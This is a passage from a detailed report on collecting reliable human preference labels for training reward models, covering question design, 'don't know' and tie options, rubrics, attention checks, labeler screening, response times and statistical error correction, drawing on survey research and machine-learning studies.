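Qi and colleagues provide some evidence from human labels. SHP contains about 385,000 preferences derived from Reddit votes. A reward model trained on the tenth of these pairs with the lowest gaps scored 70.6%, compared with 68.8% for a random tenth and 70.1% for the full dataset. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, the corresponding scores were 70.5%, 68.0% and 71.1%. The human labels on the low-gap pairs were evidently good enough to be useful.

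The lowest-gap 5% of SHP did much worse, at 62.8%. A shortage of data probably isn't the reason, because that subset still has about 19,000 pairs, and a tenth of UltraFeedback, about 6,000 pairs, was enough to score 73.3%. More of the labels may be wrong at the smallest gaps, or the pairs may be too unusual to teach the reward model much about other pairs. The researchers didn't report a score for a random 5% of SHP, which would have been a useful comparison.

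A model can also learn little from people's labels when the responses are similar. Djuhera and colleagues found that the gaps between paired responses in HelpSteer, which uses human ratings, were mostly near zero. Training Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer raised its average score across 14 benchmarks from 50.1% to 50.4%, while the best of the five datasets raised it to 54.0%. They suspect that near-identical responses weakened the training signal. But HelpSteer is also small, and about a third of its prompts were of average or poor quality, so close pairs may not be the main reason for its weak results.

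In all of these datasets, people answered before anyone selected the pairs, and nobody had to judge a long run of queries chosen for difficulty. The earlier robot experiments did combine active selection with human labelers, but they compared one selection rule with another, as in the user study by Bıyık and colleagues, or people with a simulated teacher. They don't show whether active selection beats random selection when people give the answers.

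## Which changes to the question or the answer options help?

A developer who needs labels on hard pairs can make the pairs easier to compare. In a large trial with health questions, this made people's choices much more consistent. The case for adding a "don't know" option is weaker, because people also use it to avoid thinking.

### Fewer differences to weigh

*Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* (Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, 2018) reports a choice experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults. Each of the 21 questions described two health states and asked which was better. The descriptions covered mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, each on five levels from no problems to the worst problems.

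In the ordinary version, the two states differed on all five aspects. In the easier version, three aspects were equal, so people had to weigh only two differences. The researchers also tried shading worse levels in darker purple and highlighting the aspects that differed. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts:

| Layout | Choice consistency, compared with the plain layout | Dropped out during the questions | "I could easily choose", out of 7 |
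|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, all five aspects differ | – | 13.7% | 3.9 |
| Purple shading, all five differ | No real change | 9.8% | 4.1 |
| Three aspects equal | +33% | 9.6% | 4.4 |
| Three aspects equal, highlighting | +64% | 8.2% | 4.2 |
| Three aspects equal, purple shading | +67% | 7.3% | 4.4 |

Consistency here corresponds to β, so the comparison already accounts for how close the two options were in value. Color did not improve consistency when every aspect differed, but it roughly doubled the gain when some aspects were equal, probably because people could then quickly see which aspects to ignore. The true gains may be larger than those in the table, because some people who would have quit the plain version stayed for the easier ones, and they were presumably among the less motivated.

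Making aspects equal also removed a warm-up effect. In the two layouts where all five aspects differed, people answered the first three questions 17% to 20% less consistently than their group's average. Consistency didn't decline toward the end of the 21 questions in any layout.

The drawback of keeping aspects equal is that each answer covers fewer of them. If only two of five aspects vary, each one varies in 40% of the questions. When the options are almost equally attractive, the information in an answer grows with the square of β, so a 33% gain in consistency multiplies it by about 1.78. Each question then provides about 71% as much information about each aspect as in the plain layout (0.4 × 1.78). Adding purple shading raises this to about 111%. By this rough calculation, keeping aspects equal reduces precision on its own, but color makes up for the loss. Jonker and colleagues suspect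 that keeping fewer than three aspects equal would be a better compromise.

The layouts also changed what people seemed to value. When all five aspects differed, people gave extra weight to those at the top and bottom of the list. Keeping some aspects equal reduced this effect, which looks like an improvement, since position shouldn't matter. Highlighting made people give less weight to moderate health problems and more to severe ones. It is harder to tell which of those weights were right, because a layout can make answers more consistent and still distort them.

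### What would this look like for text?

The closest equivalent is a pair of responses that share most of their text. A developer could have a model rewrite one paragraph of the long necklace answer, leave the rest alone and highlight the change. The labeler would read the shared text once and judge only the new paragraph. But DPO can work badly on pairs that share a lot of text, so the pairs that are easiest to label may be worse for training.

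Two responses written separately differ in almost every sentence, so software can't simply highlight the differences. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested a tool that let labelers choose what to highlight. When a labeler selected a word, the tool highlighted it everywhere in a news or web article and in five summaries of that article, to help the labeler see more quickly what each summary covered. Six trained annotators judged summaries of 500 articles with their usual interface and 500 with the new one. Their average agreement was 0.59 with the usual interface and 0.46 with the new one, on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

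The task changed along with the interface, so this doesn't show that highlighting does harm. The annotators had spent six months using the old interface to pick the best summary. With the new one, they chose how many of the top summaries to rank, which took longer. Agreement had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 annotations. All six annotators called the highlighting useful, but one never used it and another made more than a quarter of all the highlights. Gooding and colleagues suspect that some praised it to please their employer. Developers testing a new interface should therefore record how labelers use it as well as ask whether they like it.

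*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) has people compare two groups of recordings of an AI agent's behavior, rather than two single recordings, to make differences clearer. The agent follows one set of priorities in the first group and another in the second. A tendency that is hard to notice in one recording may be obvious in five. This could work well for short clips, but few labelers would read ten essays to answer one query.

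Splitting long responses into parts would shorten each judgment. A labeler who compares two proofs step by step can't skip the end, where de Langis and colleagues found that people read least. But the judgments of the parts may not determine which response is better overall. One bad step invalidates a proof, and an essay's paragraphs can each be good but all make the same point.

Splitting a task can also change the labels unexpectedly. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. When both questions were on one screen, people found hate speech in 41.3% of the tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. In one version with two screens, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. The order of the questions also affected the labels. The paper extended this work and found that how researchers collect labels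 also affects the performance of models trained on them.

AI judges are also sensitive to how a task is designed. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under twelve task designs. Median agreement was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 between designs. The labels varied more across these designs than human labels did across five versions of a questionnaire. Keeping only the models' high-confidence labels didn't solve this. A developer who repeats a query in the same format can therefore get consistent labels that would change if the wording changed slightly.

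### The case for a "don't know" option

A "don't know" option is meant to keep guesses out of the data. Suppose a labeler has 100 queries, and for each one the learner considers the two outputs equally likely to be better. The labeler checks 40 queries carefully, gets 95% of them right, and flips a coin for the other 60, so 68% of the answers are correct. Because the learner can't tell which answers are guesses, the 100 answers provide about 10 bits of information. If the labeler had answered "don't know" to the 60, the remaining 40 answers would have provided about 29 bits.

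But people who answer "don't know" often have an opinion. Gilljam and Granberg (1993) studied answers to three survey questions about nuclear power in Sweden, only one of which offered "don't know". Most people who chose it gave an opinion on the other two questions. Their answers to those two questions had a correlation of 0.41 and predicted 76% of their votes in a later referendum. Random answers would have had a correlation near zero and predicted about half the votes in a two-way choice.

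Evidence from knowledge tests and election polls supports the same conclusion. Dunlap and colleagues (1929) gave people a yes-or-no test and subtracted the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. People who were told to guess scored higher than those told not to, so their guesses must have been better than chance. Visser and colleagues (2000) found that pre-election polls were more accurate when pollsters asked undecided voters which way they leaned and counted the answers as real preferences.

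If the labeler's 60 guesses were right 76% of the time, all 100 answers would provide about 36 bits, more than the 29 from the careful answers alone. Even if the labeler never used a "don't know" option to skip a query they would otherwise have checked, the option would help in this example only if the guesses were right less than about 71% of the time.

### An invitation to satisfice

People do seem to use a "no opinion" option to save effort. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys. As the theory of satisficing predicts, the option was most popular among the least educated respondents, and it was more popular late in the survey and among people who put little effort into their answers.

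Offering a "no opinion" option didn't improve the answers that remained. If it had removed people without real opinions, the remaining answers should have been more stable over time, but they weren't. The researchers also varied how much a public program would cost people in taxes. People with real opinions should support an expensive program less than a cheap one, yet answers were no more sensitive to the price when the survey offered "no opinion". Many survey organizations now leave the option out.

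A more recent experiment partly contradicts this advice. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half could answer "don't know" and did so 15% of the time. The share was 38.5% for the estate tax, a subject that few people know much about. Elkjær and Wlezien later asked this half about the estate tax again, without the "don't know" option. One person who had first answered "don't know" wrote to complain that their second answer was "forced and therefore invalid."

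On average, offering a "don't know" option shifted support for a policy by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The effects were larger among people who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics. On five of the eight policies, this group's answers were closer to an even split without the option, as we would expect if some of them were guessing. The best-informed people's answers hardly changed on these five policies. On the other three, the option had no such effect on the less informed group.

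The largest shift was on the estate tax. Among the less informed people who gave an opinion, 39% wanted to keep the tax when they could say "don't know", compared with almost half when they couldn't. Random guessing can't easily explain the change, because about nine in ten of the group would have had to guess. Some may have leaned toward keeping the tax when they had to choose, or the estimate may be too high by chance.

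Random guesses make a reward model score two outputs too close together, while guesses based on length teach it to favor long responses. A "don't know" option would therefore help most when labelers who can't judge a query would otherwise rely on the same cue, such as length. It would do the most harm if the labelers who chose it could have found the answer with a little more work.

A link that lets labelers skip a query isn't an adequate substitute for a "don't know" option. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, everyone could leave a question blank, but people without a "don't know" option did so only 10 times in 19,240 answers.

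### What a tie means

The survey evidence on "don't know" doesn't apply directly to ties. Someone who answers a question about the estate tax has to recall what they know and form an opinion. A labeler has both outputs on the screen and can judge, after a careful comparison, that they are equally good. A learner that models "about equal" answers can use that judgment as evidence that the gap between the outputs is small.

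But a labeler may also click "tie" because they couldn't check the outputs or didn't read them. If one of two long proofs contains a hidden error, such a tie is worse than no answer, because the learner treats it as evidence that the proofs are about equally good. Survey respondents may also choose a neutral option to avoid admitting that they don't know.

One solution is to give labelers separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell". The developer can train on the "equally good" answers and send the "can't tell" queries to an expert or to a labeler with a search tool. Labelers then have two ways to avoid a decision, so the developer also has to make sure that neither saves them work.

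*Annotation Sensitivity* cites several studies in which respondents gave false answers to shorten a survey. If labelers must explain their choice when they pick a winner but not when they declare a tie, they have a reason to declare more ties. A developer can remove that reason by asking after each tie, "If you had to choose, which would it be?" The record then contains both the tie and the preference. The developer can use these preferences with a lower weight if they predict what other careful labelers choose, and otherwise treat the pairs as ties.

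### Changing the order

Developers can easily randomize which output appears on the left (counterbalancing). Labelers who habitually choose the left output then don't favor one model's responses over another's, but individual answers are still wrong just as often.

Suppose attentive labelers would choose output A over output B 80% of the time, but in 20% of comparisons labelers pick whichever output is on the left. A then wins 84% of comparisons when it is on the left and 64% when it is on the right. Counterbalancing gives an average of 74%. This average no longer depends on where A usually appears, but it is still too close to 50%, and a reward model fitted to it would estimate a reward gap of 1.0 instead of 1.4. Developers often collect only one label per pair, so the errors can't average out within a pair and have to cancel across many different pairs when the reward model is fitted.

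A developer could show each pair to the same labeler twice, with the sides swapped, and keep only the answers that agree. In this example, if the two answers were independent, about 60% of pairs would get the same answer twice, and 90% of those answers would favor A. But this takes twice as many judgments, and labelers may remember their earlier choice. The method also tends to discard close pairs, so it is of little use to a developer who needs labels on those.

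Counterbalancing the positions of responses can't correct a preference for length, because the longer response is still longer after the two switch sides. To counterbalance length, a developer would have to rewrite the responses, as Yang and colleagues did with legal documents, and rewriting may change the responses' quality.

### Asking how much better

A strength scale lets a labeler say whether one output is slightly or much better than the other. The developer can then give slight preferences less weight. The scale adds very little work, since the labeler has already compared the outputs.

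Alwin and Krosnick found that survey answers were more reliable when questions had more answer options and when more of those options were labeled with words. Answers to questions with a "don't know" option weren't more reliable. This favors labeling every point on a scale, for example with "A slightly better", over using numbers alone. But a labeler who always chooses the ends of the scale also counts as reliable, and a developer who takes those ratings literally will give that labeler's preferences too much weight.

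A strength scale also can't identify the most damaging errors. A labeler who misses the mistake in a confidently written proof may sincerely rate that proof as much better. Giving slight preferences less weight therefore helps with close pairs but not with pairs that are hard to check.

Labelers may reveal how difficult they find a query without being asked to rate its difficulty. In the study by Gooding and colleagues, the number of times annotators changed their top choice was significantly related to how well they agreed with each other. A developer can record these changes without giving labelers extra work and use them to decide which queries need another opinion. This wouldn't detect a quick, careless choice that the labeler never reconsidered.

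### Rubrics or comparisons?

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some number of points. Labelers who use one know what to look for, which should make it harder for them to judge a response by length alone. They also consider one thing at a time, much as they would if the response were split into parts.

The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study used both methods. For each of 30 legal tasks, a lawyer saw one document at each of the three quality levels, then either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task. The 51 lawyers made 1,539 rubric evaluations and 1,530 comparisons.

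| | Rubrics | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the better document higher, counting ties as half | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation with the intended order, after combining lawyers' answers for each task | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Comparisons appear to be faster and more accurate than rubrics, but length may account for much of the difference in accuracy. In the earlier test with reversed lengths, about two-thirds of the better documents' advantage over chance was linked to length. Without that part of the advantage, the 66.9% falls to about 56%, which is hardly better than the rubrics. This is a rough calculation, since the test didn't cover every type of pair and some of the effect of length may reflect real quality. The researchers also didn't repeat the rubric scoring with reversed lengths, so we can't tell how much length raised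 the rubrics' accuracy.

The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to this test. The researchers created the quality levels by telling a language model how much depth, precision and nuance to use, while the rubrics awarded points for particular legal content. On individual criteria, documents of different quality received the same score about three-quarters of the time. A rubric that covered depth, precision and nuance might have done better.

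The lawyers ranked three documents in about six minutes by comparing them, but needed 14 minutes with rubrics. Comparing may be easier than scoring, or the lawyers may have saved time by judging on length. Eight AI judges also did better with comparisons than with rubrics, so human fatigue can't fully explain the difference in accuracy.

Rubrics do have the advantage of showing why a document scored well. A developer can see from the individual scores whether a response earned its points for length or tone. Labelers could also work through a short checklist before choosing a winner, a combination that Yang and colleagues suggest but didn't test. For pairs with hidden errors, a checklist of particular facts to verify would probably be worth the extra minutes.

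### Letting labelers choose the easier pair

A learner that selects queries by information gain has to estimate how unsure the labeler will be. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose asking the labeler instead, using a "distinguishability query" that shows two pairs of behaviors. The labeler says which pair is easier to judge and then gives a preference for that pair only.

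Suppose one pair has a gap of 3 and the other a gap of 0.1. If the learner picked one of them at random, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the labeler would choose the better behavior about 74% of the time on average. If the labeler correctly identifies the easier pair, the figure rises to 95%. By identifying it, the labeler also shows the learner that the other pair probably has a smaller gap.

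Feng and colleagues combined this with a rule for selecting queries that are both informative and easy. They report faster learning on simulated tasks in which robots move or handle objects, particularly on simple control problems where the strength of a preference matters most. They say they expect the design to reduce mental effort.

The drawback of letting labelers choose which of two pairs to judge is that they must look at four behaviors to judge two. That may take seconds with short clips, but it could double the reading with long chatbot responses. A labeler could save effort by glancing at both pairs and choosing the one with the more obvious difference in length. Hidden errors are a problem here too, because a pair can seem easy to someone who hasn't noticed the error.

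The method also gives developers fewer direct answers about hard pairs. That is an advantage if plenty of easier pairs would give the reward model the same information. But if a developer needs to know which of two plausible medical answers is safer, knowing that a labeler would rather judge a different pair doesn't help.

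## Can motivation, screening or statistical correction repair the labels?

When a developer can't make a query easier, they can try to motivate labelers to work harder, screen out careless ones, or correct for labeling errors in training. In experiments, researchers have found it easier to slow people down than to make their answers more accurate. Most screening and correction methods assume that a labeler is equally careful with every query or that labelers make errors independently, but both assumptions can fail when labelers take shortcuts on hard queries.

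### Warnings and promises

*Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments with 913 to 3,046 people each. The software timed seven questions. People randomly assigned to the warning group saw a message if they took less than 350 milliseconds per word, too little time for most people to read the question. The message asked them to give the question enough thought and offered to let them go back. In the groups without warnings, 37% to 85% of people answered at least one question this fast. Among people who did so at least once, warnings reduced the number of fast answers by 10% to 24%. A single warning worked as well as repeated ones, and very few people quit.

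One experiment tested whether warnings made people more accurate on arithmetic questions with known answers, such as how many people out of 100 would be expected to get a disease if the chance is 10%. With warnings, 22.6% of people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly, compared with 22.0% without them. People who changed an answer after a warning weren't more accurate either.

In the same experiment, a random half of the participants were first asked to promise to read each question carefully, and 99% of them did. They gave 2.0 fast answers on average, compared with 2.4 for the others. The table shows how many people in each group answered at least six questions correctly.

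| Education | No warning | Warning | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 8.9% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Some college | 16.0% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 34.3% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 38.8% |

Only two of these differences are statistically significant: the gain from warnings among people with some college and the gain from promises among graduates. Conrad and colleagues had expected warnings to help the middle group most, because extra effort makes little difference when questions are very easy or too hard. But that reasoning doesn't explain why promises helped only the graduates. With six comparisons, the gain from warnings (p = 0.04) could easily be due to chance. The gain from promises (p < 0.001) is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that some people could have done better all along.

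*Respondent commitment* tested a similar promise in a German employment survey and checked answers against administrative records. It reports several encouraging effects, particularly when comparing people who agreed to the promise with those who declined. That comparison isn't randomized, and the people who agreed may have been more careful anyway.

Geisen and Poole (2022), in *Are You For Real*, randomly assigned 3,708 people from five online panels to a commitment request, a speed warning, one of two attention checks, or a control group with none of these. Qualtrics' *Improve data quality by using a commitment request instead of attention checks* appears to describe the same test. It reports that the commitment request performed best and that both attention checks also beat the control. Qualtrics sells survey software, and people can do better on its quality measures without giving more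 correct answers.

Warnings can also introduce bias. In *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, Clifford and Jerit (2015) found that three of four warning messages made people more engaged, but they also found some evidence that people gave more socially desirable answers. A labeler who feels watched might similarly choose the more polite or cautious response, even if they prefer the other one.

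### Shorter sessions, explanations and pay

Conrad and colleagues also provide the best evidence here on session length. In one experiment, they randomly assigned about two-thirds of people to see the seven timed questions as questions 4 to 10 of the survey, and the rest to see them as questions 60 to 66. Warnings worked equally well in both positions, but people who saw the questions later gave more fast answers. Shorter sessions would therefore probably reduce rushing, though the experiment didn't measure accuracy. In the Dutch study of health questions, choices stayed equally consistent through all 21 questions, so fatigue may matter only in fairly long sessions, but a labeler's working day is much longer than either survey.

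Some developers ask labelers to explain their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment preference dataset, describes asking for a written reason for 28% of the answers. The team removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. Signs of trouble included copied explanations and ones that an AI tool seemed to have written. The team used these measures for quality control and didn't test whether people choose more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. A sensible explanation also doesn't prove that someone chose carefully, because Wu's participants readily explained choices they hadn't made.

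A bonus for accuracy requires the developer to know which answers are accurate. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a labeler who earns a bonus for passing a test on n planted queries. As n grows, the test measures effort more precisely, but the labeler can reduce their effort to just above the passing level. The developer's loss from being unable to observe effort therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so raising n from 25 to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. If pay instead rises in proportion to the score, the loss shrinks as 1/n, and the same increase in n cuts it by a factor of 4.

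These results assume that each labeler chooses one level of effort for the whole job. But if the bonus depends only on queries with obvious answers, a labeler can earn it while guessing on every hard query. Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people, but it doesn't show whether bonuses improve accuracy, because everyone could earn one.

### What attention checks miss

An instructional check tells the labeler which answer to give, for example "select Response 2", so anyone who picks the other response probably didn't read the instruction. If labelers must pass five such checks, someone who clicks at random on every query has a 3% chance of passing them all. Someone who clicks at random on a fifth of all queries, including a fifth of the checks, has a 59% chance. Someone who clicks at random only on the hardest fifth gives just as many random answers but passes every time, because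 the checks are easy.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* describes a labeler who passed instructional checks, which tested whether people were reading TikTok comments, but gave unreliable answers. On the question of whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively, this person's average agreement with the other annotators was only 0.13 on the kappa scale, and the researchers excluded this labeler. The low agreement could have come from a different idea of what counts as negative, which an instructional check can't detect.

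Planted queries with known answers look more like ordinary work than instructional checks do. Liu and colleagues compared the two in their experiment, where people chose the safer of two chatbot responses. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were checks. With planted queries, people who passed both checks were correct on 92.2% of the other pairs, and those who didn't were correct on 81.1%. With instructional checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Planted queries therefore separated good labelers from poor ones somewhat better, but each group had only 45 people, so this difference could easily be chance.

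Liu and colleagues point out that a planted query needs a nearly certain answer, because a developer can't tell a careless choice from a thoughtful one when either response is reasonable. They used pairs on which a reward model gave one response a probability above 99.99%, and the other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well performance on planted queries predicts accuracy on hard ones.

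A developer could make a planted query hard by inserting an error into a correct proof. Labelers who don't check the proof would then fail more often, but some who do check it would also miss the error and fail. This method doesn't work for close pairs, because they have no clearly correct answer.

A labeler can also pass checks by always giving the most common answer. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes checks on which the correct rating was "not at all harmful". A person who gave nearly everything that rating would pass these checks and also look consistent, so the researchers separately flagged raters who used it very often.

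The average PreferRead labeler read at 315 to 338 milliseconds per word, faster than Conrad and colleagues' speed cut-off of 350, and skipped many words. Time spent deciding adds to these figures, but a cut-off designed for one-sentence survey questions could still flag many ordinary labelers. It would also miss someone who spends one minute on a hard pair that needs ten.

### Asking again, and asking an expert

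Another form of screening is to give labelers some queries twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model the chance that the two answers match:

chance of a match = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the share of queries that the labeler judges carefully, and δ measures how much a careful labeler's answers vary by chance. When δ is 0.1, the match rate is 95% for a labeler who is always careful and 86% for one who is careful on 80% of queries.

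The method works well if δ is small, as Liu and colleagues expect. But in the earlier three-day retest, people repeated even their strong preferences only 74% of the time. If all of those answers were careful, δ was about 0.5. The two labelers would then match 75% and 70% of the time, making them much harder to tell apart. The formula also assumes that labelers are equally likely to answer every query carefully and that they otherwise guess at random. Someone who always picks the longer response matches every time and looks like the ideal labeler.

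Expert review is less reliable for close pairs, because careful people may disagree with an expert about them. Liu and colleagues calculate that for three datasets made up mostly of close pairs, an expert would have to review 100 to 500 answers to judge one labeler reliably. They note that a company able to pay for that much review could have the experts do the labeling.

### Who gets removed

Developers often remove the labelers who agree least with everyone else. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified low-quality participants, called spammers. One had 19 spammers among 123 people who rated chatbot safety, and the other had 40 among 207 survey participants. Three methods of scoring reliability did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people. With all three,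 removing more than about 5% moved the average answer away from the genuine participants' average. On the survey data, no method classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

Most of the spammers' answers looked much like other people's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer, but the detection methods were better at finding people who answered at random. Someone who repeats the most common answer can have high agreement with other people, so the methods tended to remove people with minority opinions instead of spammers.

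Rettig and Blom (2024) report that attention varies with age, gender, education, survey experience and device, so removing inattentive respondents is also likely to bias the sample. Younger people gave more fast answers in Conrad and colleagues' experiments, so a speed cut-off would remove more of them. Removing respondents also changed the results in PluriHarms.

Excluding satisficers may affect hard questions most. In *The Effects of Satisficing on Survey Response*, Atkeson and Adams analyzed a 2012 American election survey and classified people as satisficers if they placed themselves, the two presidential candidates and the two parties at the same point on a scale from liberal to conservative. Satisficers' own views on abortion didn't differ significantly from other people's after adjustment for characteristics such as education and age. But they answered differently when asked about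 the candidates' views. For example, 46% of satisficers said Barack Obama thought abortion should always be legal, compared with 66% of others.

This fits the idea that people take shortcuts mainly on harder questions, but it could also reflect a lack of knowledge. Someone who doesn't know where the candidates stand may place them all at the same point even after trying hard. Excluding such people would make the answers more accurate on average, but the remaining respondents would know more about politics than the public does.

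Screening now also has to detect answers from AI systems. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the recruitment platform Prolific tested its own checker, which identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

### What response time reveals

Websites can record how long labelers take at almost no cost. The usual theory for using these times is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option strongly enough. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies it to preference queries. Evidence drifts toward the better output at a rate equal to the gap in value, Δ, and the labeler chooses when the total reaches 1/2 or −1/2. The chance of choosing A is then sigmoid(Δ), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average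 decision time is

average time = tanh(Δ/2) / (2Δ)

In the model's units, the average decision time is 0.25 for a tie, 0.15 for a gap of 3 and 0.08 for a gap of 6. Labelers pick the better output 95% of the time at a gap of 3 and 99.8% of the time at a gap of 6, so choices alone hardly distinguish the two, but the decision time nearly halves. If we count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(Δ/2), where Δ is the gap. Dividing this by the average decision time gives 2Δ, so the developer can calculate the gap.

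The calculation is only correct if labelers compare the outputs. A fast answer can also come from a shortcut, and a slow one from a distraction:

| | Labeler compares the outputs | Labeler doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fast answer | The difference is obvious, or the labeler has a settled opinion | The labeler uses a shortcut cue or clicks at random |
| Slow answer | The pair is close, or there is a lot to read and check | The labeler is doing something else |

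Some evidence suggests that fast answers can be good ones. Zhang and Conrad cite a 1991 study in which people who kept their opinion after hearing a counterargument had answered faster than those who changed it. But if labelers glance at two long proofs and pick the one that sounds more confident, the formula treats their speed as a sign of a large gap between the proofs. If they pick the wrong one, the error influences the reward model more than if the developer had ignored response time.

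*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes earlier work in which using response times substantially reduced the data needed for learning. It also proposes a training method that isn't biased by small errors in estimating response times, but treating every shortcut as a strong preference is a larger error.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on the weaker assumption that a labeler's faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences than their slower ones. It ranks each person's answers by speed separately, which allows for differences in reading speed, and trains the reward model to put a larger reward gap between the two options when the answer was faster. With simulated response times, it matched ordinary training using 61% to 83% of the data.

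With real response times from MultiPref, the method performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the task was too complicated, because labelers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices, which all took time. They tested two other signals of preference strength on the same data. Using the labelers' own ratings of slight or clear preference raised the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 test by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Using agreement among the four labelers raised it by 3.0 points, and this version matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

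Measuring agreement between labelers is expensive. If a developer must pay four people to judge each pair, needing 30% fewer pairs doesn't make up for the cost of the extra labels. Agreement also can't reveal a cue that all the labelers rely on.

Response time was also a poor guide to agreement in a simpler task. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. The time between labels was almost the same whether all three agreed, two agreed or none did. Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over seven batches, but the sharpest drop came after the annotators had stopped getting faster.

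Two of the three annotators also gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, possibly from fatigue. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement depended more on timing. It was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. They attribute the later spread in timing partly to university deadlines. Near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the annotators sometimes worked together, in which case the early figures overstate their reliability. Either way, removing the fastest labels would not have prevented the decline.

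### Correcting for errors afterward

The most direct correction is to collect more labels on hard queries and take the majority. A developer needs about nine labelers per query to make the majority right 95% of the time if each labeler is right 75% of the time, but about 65 if each is right 60% of the time. A modest improvement in how carefully people answer can therefore replace dozens of extra labels per query. Majority voting works only if labelers make errors independently.

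Labeler-specific models give more weight to reliable people. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each person's error rates and the correct answers together. MACE, a related model that Fleisig and colleagues tested, assumes that a person either gives the correct answer or answers from personal habit, such as always choosing "no". If errors are independent, the best weight for a labeler who is right a share p of the time is log(p / (1 − p)). One person who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time.

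Models like these can make a shared bias worse. Suppose four of five labelers always choose the longer response, while the fifth reads carefully and disagrees with them on 40% of pairs. Because the four always agree, the model rates them as reliable and gives almost no weight to the only person who read the responses. These basic models also assign each person the same reliability on every item, so they can't represent someone who is careful only with easy queries. When each pair has only one label, reliability can't be estimated from agreement between labelers.

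Other models estimate how likely each individual label is to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that people have preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that some recorded answers are then reversed. The chance of a reversal, f, depends on the content of the pair and is estimated by a neural network. If p is the chance that a careful labeler chooses A, then

recorded chance of A = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p)

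A statistical correction can allow for more errors on hard queries, but different explanations can fit the same answers. If labelers choose A 73% of the time, A's reward may be higher by 1 with no answers reversed, or higher by 3 with about 24% reversed. To choose between these explanations, the learner has to make further assumptions about how reversals depend on content, or get some careful answers for comparison.

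A developer can also give stronger preferences more weight. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) does this using judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. The method still performed well when simulated errors were more common between preferences of similar strength, but when errors were spread evenly, performance fell as the error rate rose. Neither test covers labelers who are confident but wrong, such as those who miss a hidden error.

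The last approach is to account for unreliable labels when selecting queries. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, start from a rule that chooses typical images so that every type of image has a labeled example. After each batch, a filter looks for suspicious labels. The simplest version trains several models on different parts of the data and rejects a label if fewer than half of them predict it. The learner then treats that type of image as still needing an example and requests a label for another image of that type.

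If errors cluster on hard images, requesting more labels for them could waste the labeling budget. Shafir and colleagues therefore reduce the priority of images similar to those whose labels a filter has rejected. If the filter has rejected 30% of all labels so far, these images count for 70% as much as before. The method improved results on several image datasets, but the study didn't test it on comparisons of chatbot responses. The filter also works only if a wrong label differs from the labels of similar examples. If labelers consistently choose the longer response on a topic, the wrong labels match those around them and the filter keeps them.

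### Re-asking the selected queries

All of these corrections work better if the developer knows how often labelers are wrong on the queries the learner selects. To find out, the developer can draw two random samples of queries already labeled under ordinary conditions, one from those the learner selected and one from the whole pool. The same labelers then answer these queries again with plenty of time, pay that doesn't depend on speed, tools for checking facts, and no view of their earlier answers. The developer compares how often the answers change in each sample.

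More changes among the selected queries wouldn't prove that people took shortcuts, since attentive labelers also change their minds about close pairs. The developer should therefore repeat a random half of each sample under ordinary conditions. The comparison between the two halves can separate three explanations:

- If the pairs are simply close, the original answers match both kinds of repeat about equally often.
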